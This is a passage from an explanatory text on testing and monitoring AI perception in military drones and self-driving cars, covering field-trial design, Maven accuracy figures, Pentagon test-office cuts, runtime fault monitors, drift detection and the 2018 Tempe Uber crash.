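The researchers tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. The guaranteed chance of success ranged from 69% for the farthest of ten starting points to 84% for the nearest. The vehicle always succeeded in simulated runs in the original environment, so the guarantee was correct but very cautious. The guarantee also depended on the size of the tiles they divided the area into. In a separate comparison, it rose from 4% with tiles 1 unit wide to 99.98% with tiles half as wide.

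Their second system used a camera to estimate the position of a car that had to climb a hill. The method guaranteed a 99.91% chance of success, but this guarantee applied to starting points where the car was already near the top and close to full speed. Even with only two variables, position and speed, the model needed 1,008 tiles and 100 images per tile, or about 100,000 images. A third variable with 30 possible values would raise the total to about three million. Peper and colleagues name this poor scaling as the main limitation.

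For the vehicle with the noisy target, the probability that the old intervals still applied was 65% to 78% in the original environment and zero in ten altered ones. The vehicle succeeded in only 2.5% to 51% of runs in those altered environments. These figures are medians over all tiles, so the fit could be much worse in up to half of them. The researchers also left out smaller changes because they couldn't establish whether the old intervals still applied. The method can evidently detect a change that halves the success rate, but it has not yet been shown to detect gradual changes, such as a lens slowly getting dirty.

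## Field trials

A simulation or a proof applies to the real drone only if its assumptions about errors hold in the field. Testers check this in field trials, where typical users fly the drone over real ground to search for real trucks. Each flight is expensive, so a team may get a few hundred, compared with millions in a simulator. With so few flights, testers have to record enough on each one to tell whether a failure came from perception or from the drone's decisions.

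### Recording what was really there

Each truck's satellite-navigation log is usually accurate to within a few metres, which is enough to judge reports that may be off by 50 m. But jamming can block the truck's receiver as well as the drone's. For flights with jamming, testers can park the truck on a surveyed point or track it with ground cameras or radar.

Testers also need to record everything else that looks like a truck. If the drone reports a farmer's truck of the same type, a team that logged only its own truck will count a correct detection as a false report. A second camera mounted beside the drone's own shows whether the truck was in view. Without it, testers may blame the detector for missing a truck that was hidden behind a ridge.

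The truck's log and the drone's log must use the same time. If the truck is moving at 40 km/h, a three-second difference between the logs makes a perfect position report appear 33 m off. Both logs can take their time from satellites, but during jamming the clocks run on their own and drift apart. Testers can flash a lamp in view of both the drone's camera and a range camera at the start and end of each flight, then correct the logs for any difference in the recorded flash times.

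US ranges do not yet collect such data consistently, judging by *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the annual report from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent authority on whether new weapons work. The chapter calls for investment in collecting position data from several sources, so that analysts can reconstruct ground truth on any range and for any platform. It also asks for mobile equipment to record radio signals during a test. Without these recordings, testers know that a jammer was on but not how strong its signal was where the drone was flying.

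### Choosing the conditions

Developers should not know where the trucks will be, and neither should the operators. In the earlier example, the drone often succeeded by luck because the test crew parked near its default position, a road junction. Suppose testers instead pick random points in a valley of 8 km². The chance that a default report at the junction falls within 50 m of the truck is then

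π × 50² / 8,000,000 ≈ 0.1%

If trucks can only park along 10 km of road, the chance rises to about 2%, because 200 m of that road lies within 50 m of a crossroads.

Some flights should have no truck at all. Otherwise the trial can't show how often the drone reports a truck in an empty valley.

Testers then vary the conditions by design. For each of five factors, the table gives an easy level, a hard level, and the step the factor should affect most.

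| Factor | Easy | Hard | Step it should affect most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Drone passes at 500 m (truck fills 46 pixels) | Drone passes at 1 km (23 pixels) | Detection |
| Light | Noon | Dusk | Detection |
| Clutter | Open farmland | Trees and farm machinery | Detection |
| Decoys | None | Two inflatable trucks | Identification |
| Jamming | None | Satellite navigation jammed | Input received |

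These factors give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Testers can halve the number by flying only the combinations with an even number of hard conditions (none, two or four). Each factor is then hard in eight of the 16 combinations and easy in the other eight, and each pair of levels, such as dusk with decoys, occurs in four. The effect of jamming is the average result with jamming minus the average without it. The effects of the other factors cancel because each is hard equally often with and without jamming. If the team had flown all its jammed flights at dusk, it could not have separated the effect of jamming from that of dusk.

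The team never flies with all five hard conditions at once, though that combination may matter most in a war. It should add some flights under that combination and report their results separately.

None of the five factors tests the drone's decisions directly. For that, testers need something that changes the right choice without changing the view, such as a no-fly zone between the drone and the truck. If they fly each of the 16 combinations ten times, they can add the zone in five of those flights.

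The introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) supports designed experiments of this kind as a way to get the most information from limited resources. But the ranges may not have the equipment to test the hard levels. The resources chapter calls for more movable replicas of enemy vehicles, with realistic coatings, camouflage and decoys, and for more jammers of different types. It also notes that recent electronic-warfare programs for ships had only two threat models validated by the intelligence agencies. Such limited variety matters because a detector that passes against two types of decoy may still fail against a third.

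### Scoring a flight step by step

For each flight, testers fill in a sheet with five steps. In the example, the drone flew at dusk and passed a truck at 1 km, among trees and decoys and without jamming.

| Step | Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input received | Did a usable image of the truck reach the model? | Saved images, second camera | Yes |
| Object detected | Did the detector draw a box on the truck? | Object list, truck's position log | Yes |
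| Correctly identified | Did it give the right type of vehicle? | Object list, record of vehicles on site | No, it reported a tractor |
| Right choice | Was the action acceptable, given the object list? | Logged options and choice | Yes, it searched on |
| Task done | Did a position within 50 m of the truck reach the user? | Radio log | No |

The sheet shows that the drone's decision logic responded correctly to a wrong label for the truck, even though flying away after finding it looks like a bad decision to someone on the ground. Whoever scores the decision should not know how the flight ended, because a decision that led to failure tends to look worse in hindsight.

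Suppose the team makes 160 flights while a truck is in the valley. The next table counts a flight at each step only if it passed all the earlier steps.

| Step | Flights that got this far | Flights that passed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input received | 160 | 152 | 95% |
| Object detected | 152 | 114 | 75% |
| Correctly identified | 114 | 95 | 83% |
| Right choice | 95 | 90 | 95% |
| Task done | 90 | 81 | 90% |

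Multiplying the rates gives the share of flights that passed every step:

0.95 × 0.75 × 0.83 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.51

Detection is the weakest step. If the detector found every truck and the later rates stayed the same, the drone would pass every step in about 108 flights instead of 81. Perfect decisions would raise the number only to about 86. The figure of 108 is probably too high, because trucks that are hard to detect are also likely to be hard to identify.

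The mission score would be higher than 51% if, in 11 other flights, the drone missed the truck but passed on the hour-old report from another aircraft, and the truck had not moved. The user would have received a correct position each time, so the mission score would be 92 out of 160, or 58%. Testers should report these 11 flights separately, because the drone would have failed in all of them if the truck had driven off.

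Testers can also split the rates by condition. Suppose all eight flights without usable input had jamming. Of the 57 trucks detected with decoys present, the drone identified 43 correctly, compared with 52 of 57 without decoys. Decoys therefore seem to lower the rate of correct identification by about 16 percentage points, although the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 29 points.

There is less evidence about the later steps because fewer flights reach them. With 90 right choices in 95 flights, the true rate could be anywhere from about 88% to 98%, and the range for any single condition is wider. The team can add flights in which it radios the truck's true position to the decision logic, the field version of the substitution experiment described earlier.

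Flights without a truck need a separate score. If the drone reports a truck in 6 of 40 such flights, its false-alarm rate is 15% per flight. This rate may matter more than any number in the table to a user who searches valleys that are mostly empty.

### What to settle before mission trials begin

Before the first scored flight, the team should check the sensors and feeds on the drone that will fly. It should also score the detector at its final confidence threshold in the planned conditions, and freeze the software, because results from different versions of the model can't be combined. A rehearsal flight should confirm that every log needed for the scoring sheet works.

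Testers can derive a minimum for perception from the mission. Suppose users need the drone to succeed in 80% of flights, and simulation suggests that it does so in 85% of flights in which it perceives the truck correctly. It then has to perceive correctly in at least

0.80 / 0.85 = 94%

of flights, unless it is to pass by luck. The drone in the example managed 95 of 160, or 59%. If earlier tests had already pointed to a figure that low, 160 scored flights would have been a poor use of the money.

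The team should also write down its scoring rules in advance. The rules should say whether a single box in one of 500 images counts as a detection or a fluke, and what makes a flight invalid, such as a failed receiver on the truck. If the team decides this after seeing the results, it can easily make the system look better than it is. For example, throwing out 20 of the 79 flights that failed at some step would raise the share that passed from 51% to 58%.

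In the United States, the armed services have their own test teams, while DOT&E sets policy and oversees major programs, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. The program office, which buys the system, has a schedule to meet, which gives it a reason to start field trials early. So it should supply the evidence, and the service's operational test team should decide whether that evidence is good enough to begin them. Developers can point out faults in the plan but should not have a veto, and a range safety officer should be able to stop any flight.

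Users often discover problems that no engineer thought to test for, but strict entry criteria keep them from flying the drone until its bench scores improve. DOT&E wants to shrink or even abolish the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, partly to find faults while they are still cheap to fix. Users can fly early without weakening the entry criteria if those flights don't count towards the final score. Counting them is riskier, because the drone may have had an older detector or been flown by a contractor's engineer.

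### Operators who hide errors and add their own

A field trial usually measures the drone and its operator together. An operator who notices a truck on the screen may turn the camera towards it, which makes it easy for the detector to find. The score sheet then records a detection that was due to the operator. Testers should therefore log the detector's object list before the operator touches the controls, and then log what the operator does.

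Operators can also reject correct reports. Suppose the drone sends 100 reports, of which 80 are correct, and the operator approves or rejects each one. The table compares an operator with plenty of time to one in a hurry.

| | Right reports approved | Wrong reports approved | Share of approved reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Operator with time | 72 | 5 | 94% |
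| Operator in a hurry | 78 | 15 | 84% |

The detector is the same in all three rows. When the operator has time, they remove most of the errors but also eight real trucks. When rushed, the operator mostly accepts what the drone reports, a tendency researchers call automation bias. A trial at a relaxed pace would make the drone look much more precise than it would be in a busy operation.

Real operations can move very fast. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models raised the capacity of the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting platform, from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. More than 179 data feeds flow into it. One team checking targets one at a time around the clock would have 86 seconds for each at the lower rate and 17 seconds at the higher. Several teams can share the work, so the time per target may be longer. Commanders still make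 the final decision, but Manson says the ability to cross-check is eroding.

Testers can measure how well operators catch errors by planting false detections in the reports during a trial. They might add 20 false trucks and count how many the operators approve. The planted errors need to resemble the detector's own, since operators would too easily reject a truck in a lake. DOT&E's annual report recommends well-designed surveys to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. Surveys are less useful for counting errors, because an operator who approved a false truck usually doesn't know it.

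### The Maven figures and what has followed

In evaluations with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to figures Bloomberg published in 2024. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate drops elsewhere, which would help explain the much lower figures in bad conditions.

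The 60% could cover one or more steps of a scoring sheet. If it covers both detection and identification, Maven might have detected 75% of objects and correctly identified 80% of those. If it covers only the identification of detected objects, the same 75% detection rate would mean that Maven correctly identified 45% of all objects.

The figures also don't show how well an analyst performs with Maven, which is how the military uses it. If the errors of the two were independent and the analyst always recognised which answer was right, the pair would be correct on

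1 − 0.40 × 0.16 = 94%

of objects. If the analyst simply accepted Maven's answers, the pair would be correct on 60%. The best trial would give the same images to analysts with and without the system, at the same pace.

No newer public figures seem to exist. An opinion article in War on the Rocks in August 2026 called the 2024 results the most recent available and said that nobody outside the program could tell whether the gap had closed, widened or reversed. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced Maven's vision models, lists model accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance among the objectives Maven has helped with, but gives no figure. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has also accredited two imagery models, one of them in Maven, under criteria for accuracy,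 reliability and security. Accreditation is better evidence than an unquantified claim, but without the scores an outsider can't compare the model with an analyst.

DOT&E's report for fiscal 2025, published in March 2026, provides little of the missing information. It groups weapons by service and has no chapter for AI-enabled systems. The introduction and the resources chapter discuss the department's need for better infrastructure and more skilled staff to test AI, but neither gives a detection or identification rate for any system. In the resources chapter, DOT&E says it needs staff with expertise in software integration and data analytics to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems, and that it plans to study where recent staff cuts have left gaps.

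### How much independent testing is now possible

DOT&E has far fewer people than it had two years ago. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to eliminate functions not required by law and to cut its civilian staff. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June. The authorised civilian posts in its table total 89 before the order, 30 just after it and 45 in January 2026. By January, the cyber program had nine of its original ten posts, but land warfare had only five of 19.

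The office lost a large part of its civilian workforce, whether measured against its authorised posts or its actual staff. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, while a defense official said in 2025 that the office actually had 82 civilians and 12 military staff.

The number of programs overseen by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Staff cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programs had finished testing, merged or ended. For systems with AI, the fast-track programs may matter more. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 active efforts on one fast-track route, which skips some of the usual steps in buying weapons. DOT&E staff told GAO that the services could use such routes to avoid tests required by law.

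The reorganisation also abolished a directorate that handled emerging technologies, and staff reported a lack of expertise in electronic warfare, which a trial with jamming needs. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO as saying that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". GAO also found that the changes streamlined some processes. It identified a greater risk that weapons reach troops with undocumented faults, but no confirmed case.

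GAO's October report concerns a different office, the Responsible AI Division, which helps programs apply the department's principles for AI but doesn't run operational tests. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and to give the working council for responsible AI a charter, but officials said they were unlikely to fill the posts during a restructuring.

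For the same report, GAO surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said their requirements did not align with the department's principles, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage. Identifying a risk can also be a sign of good testing, so the six are not necessarily worse than the rest.

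The Pentagon argues for moving faster because delay also leads to deaths. The Department of War (2026) argues in its January AI strategy that military AI is a race, and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". It lists test and evaluation among the areas where it wants to remove "blockers", and the Barrier Removal Board meets monthly to remove them. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as calling such barriers "operational risks". He said of the staff cuts that an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the deployment of good systems, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

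Some of this is reasonable, because a drone that finds 60% of trucks may be better than no drone, and soldiers who need one now can't wait for a perfect detector. According to the article in War on the Rocks, many of the barriers were overdue for removal, but the board can't supply the missing engineers, data and test equipment by waiving a rule. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts to DOT&E "reckless and damaging".

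If the board waived the manual's requirement to collect data on perception, a program could still run the mission trial the law requires but lack the data to explain the result. The drone would still score 58%, but nobody would know that the detector caused nearly half of the 79 failures, or that 11 successes came from an old report.

Frequent model updates also make it harder to finish a trial before its results are out of date. The strategy calls for the latest commercial AI models to reach users within 30 days of public release. At ten flights a day, the 160 flights with a truck and the 40 without would take 20 days, not counting analysis. The rule is aimed at general-purpose models, not a drone's truck detector, but a team that updated its detector as often would face the same problem.

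The strategy calls for replacing some formal testing with continuous field experiments, in which users give feedback within days. These experiments could produce many more flights than a formal trial. But the strategy requires measuring how much people use a system and how it affects missions, and neither measure shows whether a detector is right. To show that, the experiments would need tracked targets and saved object lists. The strategy also requires programs to build AI systems from replaceable modules with open interfaces. If one of those interfaces lies between perception and decisions, testers can record the object list there.

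## Monitoring during use

On real missions, no truck carries a satellite-navigation logger and nobody records what was in the valley, so testers can no longer count the trucks the drone missed. Engineers can still fit a runtime monitor that raises an alarm when the drone's picture of its surroundings looks wrong. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) sorts such monitors by whether they check the model's input, its internal activity or its output. Monitors that compare several outputs, from different sensors or different times, can count as a fourth kind.

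### Where monitors look

An input monitor checks whether an image resembles the training data. One method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Engineers train it on the detector's training images, then test it on familiar images they held back. They set the alarm threshold at the rebuilding error that only 2% of the held-back images exceed. In flight, an unfamiliar scene such as a snowy valley should produce a larger error and set off the alarm. Rahman and colleagues describe a robot that used an autoencoder this way and switched to cautious behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings. It had fewer collisions and reached its goals faster than a baseline. But plain images are easy to rebuild, so thick grey fog might not set off the alarm.

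To monitor internal activity, engineers can pick one layer of the detector, run 10,000 training images through it, and save the smallest and largest value of each number in the layer. In flight, any value outside its range raises an alarm. The ranges need some slack, because a new image similar to the training images has about a 0.02% chance of falling outside the range of any one number. With 512 independent numbers, about 10% of such images would raise an alarm. In *Progress Probes $P^2$*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) instead train probes on internal activity to estimate how far a robot has got with its task, and raise an alarm when progress departs from what they expect.

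*SAM3-O2D2* (2026) checks a detector's output using SAM3, a model that finds objects named in text. When the detector labels a box "chair", the monitor gives SAM3 the image and the word "chair", and rejects the box if SAM3 finds no chair there. In one test, the monitor rejected 5% of the detections it should have accepted under the test's rules. Almost all of these were the detector's own errors, such as a wrong label, so rejecting them was useful. Only 0.27% were real objects that SAM3 failed to confirm. The check can't reveal objects that the detector missed, because they have no box to check.

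Consistency checks can find some missed objects. If the radar reports an obstacle and the camera doesn't, at least one of them is wrong. An obstacle that disappears between two images also suggests an error, unless it has left the sensor's view.

### A fault-detection study from 2022

In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) tested consistency checks on Apollo, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. They compared the obstacle lists from its camera, lidar, radar and fusion software in six pairs, with separate tests for a difference in the number of obstacles, a position difference of at least 2.5 m, and a difference in labels.

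A failed test shows that something is wrong but not which part. If the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the radar, and those two agree, the camera is probably at fault. Suppose each sensor has an independent 5% chance of a fault. A fault in the camera alone is then 19 times as likely as a joint fault in the other two (0.95/0.05), and the ratio is higher still if two faulty sensors would only sometimes agree. The study's best method for identifying faults made this kind of calculation for all the tests at once, using probabilities learned from examples. The calculation is less reliable when several sensors share a failure.

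The researchers ran ten kinds of traffic scene in different light and weather, took samples every 0.3 seconds, and kept 165 of 1,650 samples for testing.

| Method | Correct on whether any fault was present | Correct on which faults were present |
|---|---|---|
| Blame everything that a failed test compares | 89.1% | 84.9% |
| Calculate the most probable faults | 76.7% | 93.3% |

The simple rule was better at detecting trouble, but the calculation located it more accurately. The paper's text gives the calculation's overall accuracy as 96.7%, but its table shows that this figure covers only the obstacle lists, not the software that produced them. The calculation also found only 67% of the faults. If the researchers split the samples at random, near-identical samples from one drive may be in both the training and test data, which would make all these figures too high.

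In a separate scene, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera didn't, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The alarm then lapsed for a few metres because the deer had left the radar's view and both the camera and the lidar missed it. In ten further runs, the monitor raised no false alarms. Antonante and colleagues left the response to an alarm for future work, so the study shows only that the car had time to brake.

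The number of faults such checks can locate depends on how many parts there are to compare. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) uses a rule from research on computer processors. To identify any t faulty parts with certainty, a system needs at least 2t + 1 parts, each tested by at least t others. A system with three detectors can therefore identify at most one faulty detector, and a system with five can identify at most two. The rule assumes that a working part always judges the others correctly. In the 2022 system, the guarantee covered five simultaneous faults if the tests never erred. It covered none if a test could miss any fault, and such tests are the easiest to build.

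### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

Many input and activity monitors are out-of-distribution detectors, which detect input unlike the training data. Such input does not always lead to wrong output, and errors can also occur on familiar input. For example, the drone may easily find a truck on red soil that was absent from its training data, but miss one under a familiar tree.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that out-of-distribution detectors, which are meant to flag unfamiliar input, often can't recognise it. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A monitor that measured how far the network's internal activity for each image was from its activity for the training images scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network represented dogs much like cats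 because it had never needed to tell them apart. Choosing the most useful internal features didn't solve this, because features that helped to detect one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. Monitors based on the network's uncertainty can also fail, because the network can be uncertain about a familiar but ambiguous image and confident about an unfamiliar one.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested directly whether monitors flag images in which a detector has missed a person. They trained their own monitor on images labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone. It compares the detector's internal activity with that of DINO, a general-purpose vision model. The first column below gives the probability that a monitor rates an image with a missed person as more suspicious than one with no missed person. The other columns give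 the detector's recall on the images the monitor accepted, with the monitor's threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate on familiar images.

| Monitor | Ranks the two images correctly | Recall, familiar images | Recall, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| Distance to nearest training images | 54.3% | 65.1% | 32.8% |
| Trained on the detector's failures | 92.9% | 84.5% | 34.2% |

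The out-of-distribution detector was barely better than chance on familiar images, and two others did no better. The comparison favours the trained monitor because it had seen examples of failure. But another monitor trained with the same labels, using DINO but not the detector's internal activity, reached a recall of only 69.1%, so labels alone don't explain the result.

The trained monitor raised recall by setting images aside and leaving the people in them out of the count. It didn't find any people who had been missed. Its advantage shrank on the unfamiliar images, which included cartoons, tattoos and bad weather. In bad weather alone, recall rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper concludes that recall is about 85% on both familiar and unfamiliar images, but its results contradict this. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites studies in which methods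 tuned to detect unfamiliar input generally did worse at detecting errors.

Unfamiliar input can still be worth flagging when the output happens to be right. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a model can give a confident, correct answer by coincidence when the image no longer contains enough information to justify it. The drone's reports from the road junction were correct by this kind of coincidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds that safety claims hold only in a stated context, so someone has to know when the system leaves it. A proof likewise holds only under its assumptions, so someone has to know when those no longer hold. A team therefore needs one monitor for unfamiliar conditions and another for likely errors, and should test each against its own purpose.

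### Vision-language models as monitors

A team might ask a vision-language model to check its own answer. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) suggests that this adds little, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. When models had to click on objects, a second call to the same model repeated 64% to 83% of the errors. In an analysis of 260 items, a repeat call caught 4 of GPT-6.1's 23 errors, while a different model caught 14 but also set more items aside. When both checks accepted 93% of items, the repeat call caught 6 errors and the different model caught 9, a difference that could easily be chance with so few errors.

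Zimmermann and colleagues also replaced DINO in their monitor with two models trained on images and captions. Recall on familiar images stayed within one point of its level with DINO, so training on language brought no clear benefit there.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) uses a second model to check whether a driving model's explanation of its plan fits the planned path. The best version also gives the second model the path's position relative to the lane. False alarms were still common, and some unsafe paths matched their explanations.

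### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor checks the drone's perception once a second for 100,000 seconds, or about 28 flying hours, and 100 of these time windows contain a fault. The monitor detects 95% of faults and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other windows. It gives

0.95 × 100 = 95 right alarms

0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998 wrong alarms

In normal use, where faults are rare, only 4.5% of the monitor's alarms are correct, and the operator gets an alarm about every 48 seconds. In a test set where half the windows contain a fault, 98% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Test reports should therefore give the number of false alarms per hour of normal use as well as precision.

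| False-alarm rate per window | Right alarms | Wrong alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

One way to reduce false alarms is to sound the alarm only after three suspicious windows in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them to about one in 100,000 windows. But a strange-looking field can fill the view for a minute and make every window suspicious. The rule would also miss a fault that lasts only one second.

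A monitor's false-alarm rate can also rise in new surroundings. *MOON* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that follow written directions. Its designers used scenes the robot had trained in to set the false-alarm rate at 10% of successful runs. In one test in new scenes, the rate was 13%, and the monitor raised no alarm in 44% of failed runs.

### Slow change

Drift is slow change in the sensors, the targets or the surroundings. Dust may wear down a lens, drivers may start covering their trucks with nets, or farmers may harvest the fields. The Department of Defense's manual requires test organisations to enable "timely detection of data drift", but it doesn't prescribe a method.

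A limit on each day's readings reacts slowly to small changes, so engineers can add the changes up. Suppose the drone's images have an average sharpness of 100 with a clean lens, and the daily average varies with a standard deviation of 2. Each day, the engineers update a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + 99 − today's sharpness)

They raise an alarm when the total passes 10. If dirt lowers the average sharpness to 97, the total grows by about 2 a day and passes 10 after about six days. A rule that triggers an alarm only when a single day's sharpness falls below 94 would take about 15 days on average. With a clean lens, either rule should give a false alarm no more than once every two years, if the daily readings are independent and normally distributed.

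The engineers should keep the original reference of 100. If they compared each week only with the week before, a loss of 1% a week would never look alarming, although the images would lose 23% of their sharpness in half a year.

A drift alarm shows only that the data changed. Images get darker in winter, for example, but the detector may still work well. Perception can also get worse without triggering an alarm. If the number of reported trucks falls by half, there may be fewer trucks, or drivers may be hiding them better. To find out which, the crew can fly over a truck at a known position every week, sometimes with the truck under a net.

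### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest estimate uses the detector's confidence. If that confidence is well calibrated, 200 boxes with an average confidence of 0.9 should contain about 180 real trucks. The team most needs the estimate when conditions change, but calibration often fails then, as in the Air Force program that Simpson described.

Confidence scores also don't show how many trucks the detector missed. Engineers can estimate this with a method biologists use to count animals. If detector A finds 80 trucks, detector B finds 75, and 60 of these are the same trucks, then A found 60 of B's 75, so its recall is about 80%. This works only if the two detectors miss trucks independently. In the nuScenes results of Cao and colleagues, the camera detector found 46% of all labelled objects but 63% of those that the lidar detector found, so the method would have overstated the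 camera detector's recall by 17 percentage points.

A third approach is to train a second network to predict the detector's score. Rahman and colleagues describe one that predicts average precision over a sliding window of images. The network learns from past successes and failures, so it may be wrong about new kinds of failure.

No monitoring method can detect every change. If an opponent puts out inflatable trucks that look exactly like real ones, the images and the system's internal activity and confidence stay the same while its precision drops sharply. Only outside evidence, such as a patrol's report, can reveal the drop. Teams should therefore also label a small random sample of images from real missions and check some of the labels on the ground.

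### What follows an alarm

Rahman and colleagues list three responses: switch to a simpler but safer system, hand control to a person, or enter a fail-safe mode. The Department of Defense's manual adds a return to an earlier software version, which helps if an update caused the fault but not if the cause is physical, such as a dirty lens. The fallback must not depend on the part that failed. For example, a drone that needs satellite navigation to fly home can't do so when the signal is jammed.

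The time available limits the choice of response. In the deer scene, the car could have braked after the alarm, but a driver who needed ten seconds to take over would have been too late. If a car fails to detect poor visibility, there is even less time to respond.

Responding to an alarm can also do harm. In the same test of *MOON*, the alarm sounded in 527 of 1,839 runs, 152 of which would have succeeded without intervention. The recovery routine completed 43.7% of the 375 runs that would have failed, or about 164, but caused 44.7% of the 152 that would have succeeded to fail, or about 68, for a net gain of 96 runs. If a routine with the same rates responded to the 95 right and 1,998 wrong alarms in the earlier example, each in a separate mission, it would save about 42 missions and cause about 893 to fail.

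Responses to frequent alarms should therefore disrupt the mission very little. At the lower threshold, the drone can mark a position as unconfirmed or make a second pass. It can abandon the mission only at a much higher threshold. Testers should include these responses in their closed-loop tests and field trials, because a monitor that detects most faults can still make missions worse.

### Changes that reopen earlier findings

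The manual requires programs to set criteria for further testing after a system enters service, and to plan how they will spot changes in design or environment that may call for it. It names new sensors, new data, new data feeds and a changing threat as reasons to evaluate performance again. It leaves the detailed criteria to each program. For the drone, they might look like this:

| Change | Earlier findings to reopen |
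|---|---|
| New camera or lens | Calibration, detection range, detector scores, effects of fog and dirt |
| New data feed | Delay, units and false positions, fusion with other sources, decisions when the feed is wrong |
| Retrained or compressed detector | Scores on independent data, altered-input tests, proofs, tolerance of the decision logic |
| New decision logic | Tolerance for perception errors, choices made with the true object list |
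| New region or season | Coverage of conditions, detector scores, field trials |
| New decoys or camouflage | Identification scores, hostile tests, field trials |

Most of these changes also require retesting the monitor itself. A monitor trained on one detector's internal activity can't be trusted with a retrained detector, and a new camera may shift every image past the old alarm threshold.

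## Accident and incident investigations

Some faults that monitors miss cause accidents. An accident provides evidence from real use, which no test fully reproduces, but investigators can't choose its conditions or repeat it. Road vehicles provide the best public examples, because official inquiries and company filings describe what some of the cars perceived.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo testing Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's log. The table is based on the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving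 System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Moving along the next lane or standing still |
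| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane. The car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path. The system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path. An alert sounds and the system starts a plan to slow down gradually |

The car's sensors worked. Uber had recalibrated them five days before the crash, the log recorded no failures, and the radar detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before impact. The software then misinterpreted the detections. Each time it changed the object's label, it ignored the object's earlier positions, and without them it could not determine her direction. If a label lasted long enough, the software assumed a typical goal, which for a vehicle or a bicycle was to continue along its lane. It therefore predicted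 that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane, when she was walking into the car's path.

The software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

The decision logic then made things worse. To avoid hard braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second pause in which the system checked the hazard and the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would slow down gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

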